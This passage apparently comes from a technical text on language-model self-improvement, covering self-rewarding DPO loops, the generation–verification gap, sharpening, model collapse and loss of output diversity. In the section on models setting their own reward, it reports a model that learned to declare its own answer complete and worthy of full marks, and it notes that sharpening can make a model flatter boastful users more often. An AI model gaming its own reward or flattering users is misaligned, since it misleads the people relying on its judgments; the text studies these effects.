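4. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropped ties, and ran DPO with β = 0.1.

The grading prompt awards up to five points, adding one for each criterion the answer meets: it is relevant, covers a substantial part of the question, answers the basic elements usefully, is clear and well organised, and shows expert quality without padding. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total. The prompt's wording greatly affects how well the model's rankings match people's. With this rubric, a model that had seen no grading examples ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people did. The same model matched people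 on 26.6% of pairs when the rubric instead described five quality levels and asked it to choose one.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the initial fine-tuning, so the loop ran twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942.

| | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
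| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also doubled in length, and judge models tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, though people often favour longer answers too.

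*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provides a better check because it includes a version of the self-rewarding loop with a control on length, run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5% while the average answer length rose only from 1,899 to 2,005, so longer answers can't explain all of the improvement.

The improvement in judging is harder to assess. The model became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples, which suggests that answering and judging support each other. But the two rounds of DPO added only 3.0 points of agreement with people, compared with 13.6 from the original grading examples. On a test set of 541 examples, a 3.0-point change could partly be chance.

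The loop still depended on people and other models. People wrote the rubric and the seed answers, another model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when each round of training should stop. The model being trained supplied only the answers and the labels on the pairs. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation and saw little or no gain in mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later tried to fix that weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

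### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also has the model compare its own gradings. In the first two rounds, DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse gradings as well as pairs of answers, and later rounds use only pairs of answers. *SERL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, ranking answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win and rewarding the judge for being consistent. This raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen3-8B from 52.4% to 59.9%. However, consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is also consistent.

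DPO offers another way to score, with no grading prompt at all. As in SeRA, a developer can use the implicit reward β log(π₁/π_ref) from a first round on labelled pairs to score responses for the next. If the second round takes π₁ as its reference model, its ideal policy is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second round repeats the first round's changes. For the four responses about 91 at β = 1, the first round raises the probability of A from 25% to 76%, and the second raises it to 95%. If the original labels had favoured the false reason, it would have become more likely in the same way. The implicit reward is useful because it also scores new responses that the labelled pairs never covered.

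### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-judging relies on the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it an exact definition and measured it.

Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from model f, for example its accuracy. A judge g gives each answer a score, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Write f[w(g)] for the distribution of answers after this filtering. The gap is

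$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When the model judges its own answers, g is f. Suppose the model gets a prompt right 25% of the time, and passes 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of all its answers, 20% are right and pass, and 30% are wrong and pass. So 40% of the passing answers are right, and the gap is 15 points. If the model passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gain by its original distance from a perfect score. Here the relative gap is 15/75, or 20%.

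The definition separates the quality of the judging from the effect of training. A model improves by exactly the gap if it fits its filtered answers perfectly, and can improve by less if it doesn't.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per prompt. On mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before grading. The relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. The smallest Qwen models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had no gap with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems.

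Two other tasks gave a more surprising pattern:

| Qwen-2 model | Natural Questions, accuracy | Gap | 4 × 4 sudoku, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On factual questions the gap was close to zero at every model size. A model that can't recall who wrote a book has no easier way to check a proposed name. This limits self-judging, but training on selected answers can still work with a separate judge. In the factual-recall experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, which used such a judge, both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the same benchmark.

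Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from judging their own answers. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed to check a solution, and had probably seen far less sudoku-checking than mathematics-checking in pre-training. A particular model may therefore be unable to check answers to a task even when checking is easier than solving in principle.

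The gap grew when a more capable model judged the same writer, but shrank when a more capable model wrote for the same judge, because its mistakes were harder to spot. So a model that improves at both writing and judging may gain no more from each round than before.

All the models graded their own answers generously, most often giving them 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. Combining grading methods helped somewhat. For the 72B Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three methods, and 3.7 points when only the answers that passed all three were kept.

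### Sharpening: concentrating on what the model already favours

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own outputs makes existing information easier to reach, even if it cannot create new information. A model needs little compute to calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be intractable. Training can do that search once and store the result in the weights, a process they call *sharpening*.

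The simplest version uses the model's own log-probability as the score:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Let y\*(x) be the response to which the base model gives the highest probability. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give the base model's top-rated response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

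Both of the methods in the loop can sharpen a model. In the SFT version, the developer samples many responses, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes on it. A variant of DPO with the same score has the ideal policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, it squares every probability and rescales the results. This resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it acts on whole responses instead of single tokens.

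The number of samples needed to find the model's favourite response depends on how rare that response is. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the base model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the average of 1/π_base(y\*(x) | x). If the favourite appears once in a thousand samples, a developer needs on the order of a thousand samples to find it. The favourite may be far rarer for long texts, so they also analyse a looser goal that accepts nearly optimal responses. In favourable cases, a version that actively explores new responses does not need this many samples.

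Sharpening improves accuracy only if a model's high-probability responses tend to be right. A fully sharpened model is correct on exactly those prompts where the base model's most probable response is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics, logic, science questions and a number puzzle. Keeping the most probable of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every model and task they tried. Results were mixed against greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

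Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept some of the benefit. One small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, improved on its original greedy accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic task and only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

Selection by probability also failed when the base model was weak at a task, because its confidence was a poor indicator of correctness. The method sometimes picked short answers that skipped the reasoning, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. Dividing the log-probability by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally worked better.

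Most of the gain in the Resonance chemistry experiments came from answers the model could already reach, which fits the idea of sharpening. However, these experiments used an answer key, not the model itself, to score the answers.

### What the 2026 guarantees prove

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds of a DPO-style method. In each round the current policy's log-probability is the reward, and the current policy is also the reference model. After T rounds with n examples each, their main theorem states that, with high probability,

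$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its favourite response, y\*_T. On the right, γ measures how far the favourite leads the runner-up. κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the initial model's favourite, so it is large when that model is unsure. The constant c is the favourite's lowest probability on any prompt in any round.

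The term B_T, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues say this explains why self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. However, their definition of c includes the initial model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. B_T is therefore never larger than A, which is constant across rounds, and extra rounds can at most halve the sum of the two. A very uncertain initial model has a small c, which keeps the bound weak in every round.

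The more important limitation is the target. The theorem concerns the final model's confidence in whatever it happens to favour, and a correct answer appears nowhere in it. Suppose a model asked whether 91 is prime has three possible responses, and repeats the process with β = 1:

| Response | Start | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 46% | 73% |
| "No, because 7 × 13 = 91" | 35% | 36% | 25% |
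| "No, because 91 is divisible by 3" | 25% | 18% | 2% |

At the start, 60% of the samples give the correct answer, "no". After three rounds, only 27% do. By the theorem's measure this is progress, because the model has become more certain. Scoring samples by whether they match the most common final answer would have reinforced "no", so the outcome depends on the choice of self-reward, even though all the information comes from one model.

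Fu and colleagues defend log-probability as a reward by citing work in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues' results also support it for mathematics. But in Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model instead grades each answer against a written rubric, and the grade may not match the answer's probability. The theorem doesn't cover that loop, so it can't explain why the loop worked.

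The assumption has even less support for values. If a model's most probable reply to a boastful user is flattery, sharpening makes the model flatter such users more often. The same process would make a model that leaned towards honesty more reliably honest.

### Why progress stalls

When Song and colleagues repeated self-judging on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came merely from learning the required answer format. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also fell over the rounds, a sign that the models' outputs were becoming less varied.

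The gap can close while many answers are still wrong, because repeated filtering doesn't remove errors that the judge consistently misses. In the example where filtering raised accuracy from 25% to 40%, suppose the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If training reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, every answer passes after one round, though 60% are still wrong. If the judge's errors were random each time instead, a second round would raise accuracy to 57%, and later rounds would raise it further.

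DPO has an additional problem, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace to the pairs. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and they come to resemble its best ones. With h_w and h_l as the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, they prove that

$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

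The left-hand side is the size of the difference that drives a DPO step. As the two representations converge, it goes to zero and training stops. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size over four rounds. Labels are also less reliable when the two answers are this close, so the remaining updates may push the model in the wrong direction.

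Their remedy takes the two sides of each pair from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The chosen response is the current model's best answer. The rejected one is the worst of the fourteen, which often comes from the initial model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
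4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen response, it takes that place.
5. DPO on the improved pairs turns the current model into the next one, and the future model has done its job.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama model won 29.4% of comparisons with their method and 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.4 with their method, against 21.5.

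These are large differences for similar amounts of computation, but it is less clear how long the method would keep working. After many rounds, the policy may no longer make the initial model's mistakes, and training against them would then teach it little. The judge also relied partly on another model, since GPT-4o had checked the examples used to train it to grade.

Fine-tuning on only the best self-rated answers did much worse. In the same study, a model's length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that preference pairs helped but adding only positive examples did not. When a model judges its own answers, the rejected ones seem to provide much of the useful signal.

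A model that also writes its own questions can write invalid ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that invalid questions became more common from round to round. A common quality check, keeping only questions on which the model's answers agreed, further increased the share of invalid questions in the training data.

Different models make different mistakes, so they can partly correct one another. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train several models together, without shared weights. Each model's reward came from the others, so its judges were external, but they had no answer key. Accuracy rose by 3.0% to 8.6% on average across seven text benchmarks, and mixing model families and sizes reduced the errors the models had in common.

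### When the model sets its own reward

The loops described so far judged answers by a rubric, a probability or a majority. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed these criteria. After each answer, the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B gave itself a reward from 0 to 9. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings, and others posed moral dilemmas. Training used reinforcement learning (GRPO) rather than rejection sampling or DPO.

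Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, one declared loyalty to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say that its own answer was complete and deserved full marks. The original model always denied being conscious. Many trained versions claimed to be conscious, but Zhong notes that many of them also said yes to almost any question.

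The original model usually gave itself high marks, and without criteria, the small differences between marks that GRPO learns from had little to do with quality. Chance differences early in a run could then have set its direction, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project and did not vary most of the design choices. The runs also lacked the rubric and human-ranked grading examples that constrained the judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

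## Why do the outputs narrow, and what slows it?

In most loops where researchers have measured variety, the model's answers become less varied from round to round. Some variety is lost by chance, because a model trained on a finite sample loses the responses that the sample happened to miss. The rest is lost through selection, which moves probability towards responses that score highly. Drawing more samples and keeping old data can nearly eliminate the chance losses. Narrowing by selection is how the loop improves a model, so a developer can only limit it.

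### Narrowing by chance

Suppose a model trains on n of its own responses to a prompt, with no selection, and reproduces their frequencies exactly. We can measure its variety as the probability that two responses drawn from it differ. On average, each round multiplies this probability by 1 − 1/n, because two draws come from the same training example with probability 1/n. After three rounds, 42% of the variety remains with 4 responses per prompt, and 99.7% with 1,000. Real models learn from many prompts at once and don't copy the frequencies exactly, which should slow the loss.

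This is the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. In their account, the model first forgets rare cases and later blends distinct kinds of data together. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. They show that even the original results don't all fit one definition. The mathematical example repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples. The curve narrows, but the average error grows without limit because the curve's centre wanders. In the language experiment, a model with 125 million parameters trained on its own text for several generations. Its perplexity on real text rose, then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

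*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs are a poor guide here because a developer usually trains only one model. In its experiments, the variety of the final model vanishes with probability one.

These loops discard the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that, for linear regression, the squared error on test data grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new synthetic data replace the old, but stays below a fairly small constant if they are added to the old. When data accumulate, the newest batch at round t is only 1/t of the dataset, so its random error adds to the total with a weight of about 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the point to networks of models, where a model can train entirely on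 synthetic text without collapsing if the text comes from a stable source.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Their argument concerns pre-training on web data. An alignment loop often replaces its earlier data with responses from the current model, because on-policy responses tend to work better, but it runs for only a few rounds. It also selects which responses to train on, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats selection by an independent criterion as a different process from self-imitation.

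### Narrowing by selection

Selection narrows a model even when samples are unlimited. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved this for a loop much like rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, a person sees K samples and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's score. The next model matches the distribution of the picks exactly. They show that

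$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where r_max is the highest score the initial model can reach. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance in e^r. Over many rounds the average of e^r rises to its maximum and the variance falls to zero. The loop therefore improves by using up differences in quality among the model's responses, and stops when none are left.

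Responses can still differ after their scores have lost all variance. In the limit, the policy is the initial model restricted to its top-scoring responses. If exactly two wordings share the top score and start with probabilities of 3% and 1%, they end at 75% and 25%. Exact selection by a verifier likewise keeps all correct solutions in their original proportions.

In practice, correct solutions disappear too. Sampling error removes some, and a pure reward objective doesn't restore them, because a policy that always gives the same top-scoring answer is already optimal. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) identify another reason, using a simplified model of reasoning in which the policy uses the same mix of approaches for every question of a given type. Approaches that work on most of the questions gain probability at the expense of those that work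 on few. Rejection sampling fine-tuning eventually drives out the rare approaches, including some that are the only way to solve certain hard questions. The proof assumes that rarer approaches work on proportionally fewer questions; a rare approach that worked on every question would gain probability instead.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on an image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced only aeroplanes. They then scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whatever the class. This score favoured no class explicitly, yet the proportions of the classes became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of each round's data were real pictures, the classes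 stayed roughly equal and the score still rose before levelling off.

They also prove a limit on how far such a mixture can move. Let s be the share of each round's training data that consists of picked samples, with the rest always coming from the original distribution. In terms of s, their bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1-s}{1-Ks} \qquad \text{for } s < \frac{1}{K}$$

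With four samples per pick, the theorem guarantees that the policy never moves further than 0.41 nats if 10% of the data are picked, or 1.39 nats if 20% are. It gives no guarantee at 25% or more, so more than 75% of the data must be old for the theorem to help. Few developers would keep that much old data in a loop meant to improve the model.

### How the settings decide where the loop ends

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study what happens in the long run when a developer repeats preference training. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses and a matrix P that records how often raters prefer each response to each of the others. They mainly analyse identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that scores a response by how often it beats the sampled responses, and they reach similar conclusions for DPO.

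Each round updates the policy by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\eta\,w_t(y)}, \qquad w_t(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu_t(y')\,P(y \succ y'), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

α controls how closely the reference model follows the current policy. At α = 0 the developer keeps the original reference model, and at α = 1 replaces it with the latest policy every round. λ is the share of samples drawn from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source, π₀. η is the strength of each update. Chen and colleagues call it β, but a larger value allows more movement, whereas a larger β in DPO allows less.

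Take two responses, with raters preferring the first 80% of the time. Against a sample of the first response, the first wins 50% of comparisons and the second 20%. Against a sample of the second, they win 80% and 50%. Either way the first response leads by 0.3, so λ makes no difference in this case. At η = 5, with a uniform starting policy and original reference model, the log-odds L of the first response follow

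$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + 1.5$$

| Probability of the first response | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| After two rounds | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With a fully refreshed reference model (α = 1), the policy ends up always giving the first response, even though raters prefer the second one time in five. For α below 1, the log-odds of the first response over the second settle at 1.5/(1 − α). At α = 0.9 that is 15, so the policy gives the second response about once in three million times. If the original reference model had favoured the second response by 80% to 20%, the final log-odds would be only 1.4 lower.

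With more than two responses, the on-policy share matters as well. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores of the four answers about 91 imply that raters prefer A to C 95% of the time and B to C 82% of the time. Comparisons with C therefore separate A from B by only 13 points, while comparisons with A or B separate them by 32. If all four answers are equally common in the samples, A's overall win rate is 22 points above B's. Once the policy produces only A and B, the lead is 32 points, and the same η pushes A and B further apart. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of preferences in which a few good responses stand well above many poor ones.

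They identify three kinds of long-run behaviour:

- **Convergence.** The policy settles at a single point, whatever its start, if α + (ηλ/2)‖P − ½‖ < 1. The double bars denote the spectral norm, which is larger when preferences are stronger. In the two-response case it is 0.3, so with fully on-policy samples the condition requires α < 0.25. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the policy also settles at α = 0.5.
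- **Entropy collapse.** Entropy is the average of −log π, and it is zero when the policy always gives the same response. Suppose the responses have a clear order and preferences are stronger between responses further apart in it. At α = 1, entropy eventually falls in every round and the top response takes all the probability. At smaller α the policy stops short of that, but it gets arbitrarily close as ηλ/(1 − α) grows.
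- **Oscillation.** Raters who weigh several qualities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of these preferences has probability ½ + a, and the reference model and off-policy source are uniform, the equal mixture of all three is unstable when α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1. The policy then keeps moving towards whichever response beats its current favourite. With 80% preferences and on-policy samples, this takes an η above 5.8 if the reference model is fixed and above 2.5 at α = 0.9. With a fully refreshed reference model, any η is enough.

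To test the rule on more realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They built a preference matrix for each set of four responses. For each pair in the set, they chose one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a probability. This gave 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. They applied the update 3,000 times to each matrix. Raising α or ηλ made the policies on cyclic matrices swing more on average, and brought the entropy of the policies on ordered matrices close to zero.

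The simulations are weak evidence that real loops oscillate, because they did not train a language model and the random choice of quality for each pair helped create the cycles. Real loops also run for two to six rounds rather than thousands. Entropy collapse is the more practical concern, because three rounds are enough to reach 99% in the two-response case. Repeated best-of-n compounds just as quickly.

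### What happens to language models

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured variety in a closed loop. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on existing solutions, then trained it on its own solutions for four more rounds with rejection sampling fine-tuning, DPO, or the two in alternation. Single-answer accuracy rose, by as much as 11 points on GSM8K, but the model's 50 sampled solutions per problem became more similar in wording and meaning, and on GSM8K also in the equations they used. This held for both correct and incorrect solutions. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than rejection sampling fine-tuning.

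The model from the first round had failed some problems that the trained model solved, but it could solve nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. The chemistry model Resonance likewise gained far more with one sample than with nine.

Narrowing may also have hurt performance on unfamiliar problems. After training on GSM8K, the models that used fine-tuning, alone or in alternation with DPO, got worse at algebra problems from MATH. The model trained with DPO alone improved overall, but the gap between its accuracy on the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety caused these results, though they did not test that explanation separately.

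Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed recent measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the pre-trained model's variety remained after each stage.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
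|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Much of the training data came from other models, so these figures describe the training stages rather than a closed loop. The data appear to matter as much as the method. The Think model learned from the worked solutions of just two teachers and immediately lost most of its variety, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and trained on more varied data, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with 93% for Think.

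The answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the Think model used more varied phrases than the pre-trained model, even though its stories were more alike. A developer who counts distinct phrases could therefore miss the narrowing.

Narrowing also reduces what a user gains from extra attempts. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pre-trained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Think scored 87.7% with one attempt and Instruct scored 81.2%, but when one correct attempt out of 16 was enough, Instruct scored 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

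Studies disagree about how often pass@k falls. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports a fall. As SFT of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model went on, 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem came to share the same answer and arithmetic steps, and much the same text. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent fall in models trained with reinforcement learning. When their accuracy with one attempt rose, their accuracy with 5 or 10 attempts generally rose too.

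Differences in the number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which base models overtake models trained with reinforcement learning only when both get many attempts. A narrower model can still solve more problems than its predecessor within ten attempts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed.

Meta found a more specific loss while training Llama 2. The third version of the chat model, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta noticed this by reading the outputs and reports that adding back samples from earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures. An average measure of variety would probably not have revealed the loss of one small skill.

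### When narrowing is wanted

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from eliminating wrong programs. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, 38% remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for a test of following formatting instructions, where the models had stopped producing many of the acceptable answers.

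A developer usually wants a model to answer a factual question or refuse a dangerous request the same way every time, at least in substance. If its responses to dangerous requests vary, one attempt in twenty might get harmful help.

In creative writing, there is a trade-off between quality and variety. The post-trained Olmo models' stories beat the pre-trained model's in over 97% of comparisons but had 63% less variety. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think model's responses lost 78% of their variety. The model may now present a single view where people reasonably disagree, although the measurements can't show which views disappeared.

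Narrowing also makes a model's errors more consistent when its most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for every model, because the models had converged on the misconceptions that the questions test for.

Even a developer who ultimately wants one reliable answer needs varied responses during training. Ferbach and colleagues' inequality guarantees a gain from a round only when the responses differ in score.

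### What slows it

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tested two remedies over six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B: reusing the samples from all earlier rounds, as Meta had done, and choosing varied responses for the preference pairs. To choose the responses, they removed extreme outliers, which they suspected of lowering accuracy, then picked one response at random and repeatedly added the one that made the selected set most varied. In this table, variety is the average distance in meaning between correct solutions, and each round drew 50 samples per problem.

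| Data for the pairs | GSM8K variety | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 50 attempts | MATH variety | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest samples | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| Samples from all rounds | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% | 0.247 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| Varied choice from latest samples | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% | 0.264 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| Varied choice from all rounds | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

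Choosing varied pairs kept the outputs more varied than reusing old samples did, and neither reduced single-attempt accuracy. But the extra variety did not help the model solve more problems within 50 attempts, and on MATH the most varied model solved slightly fewer. Many of the differences between solutions are probably in presentation, and changing the presentation doesn't help with a problem the model can't solve.

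Drawing more samples alone did not slow the narrowing. In the ordinary loop, going from 10 to 50 samples per problem lowered variety on MATH from 0.247 to 0.228. Each result comes from the best of six rounds on one model, so small differences mean little.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build the preference for variety into the labels. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

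1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score each one.
2. Form a good group from the responses whose scores are close to the highest, and a poor group from those close to the lowest. A threshold sets how close they must be.
3. Mark the most unusual response in the good group as chosen and the most typical one in the poor group as rejected.
4. Train on the pair with the normal DPO loss.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, it contains rare words, or a judge model selects it. When the threshold is zero, the method simply pairs the best response with the worst.

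Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Ordinary DPO reduced variety, and reduced it more with fresh samples at every step than with a fixed set, because on-policy responses narrow as the model does and the model then learns from them. DivPO with fresh samples increased the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO, and its outputs were of higher quality than ordinary DPO's. Raising the sampling temperature to get more variety sharply reduced quality.

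In a test that asked for story keywords, DivPO increased variety by 74.6% with similar win rates. This task has many equally good answers, which is where the method should work best. In mathematics, an unusual response that passes the verifier is more likely to be a false positive than a common one.

Keeping the original reference model is the simplest remedy in Chen and colleagues' analysis, but it also limits improvement. In the two-response case, the better answer stays at 82%. A reference model can also preserve only the variety it still has. If DPO starts from a model like Think after SFT, the reference has already lost 62% of its variety.

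The Olmo results suggest that the earlier data may matter more than the reference model. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety without a KL penalty. They were also less accurate, but Karouzos and colleagues found one pair of models with similar accuracy, about 49% on algebra. In that pair, the model trained only with reinforcement learning had twice as much variety among its correct answers as the Think model with its reasoning switched off. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT data from several teachers, but this may only delay the loss, since the Think and Instruct models ended with similar variety.

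Bu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, leaving out easy questions or adding a KL penalty protects rare lines of reasoning. Easy questions provide few DPO pairs anyway, so leaving them out loses little.

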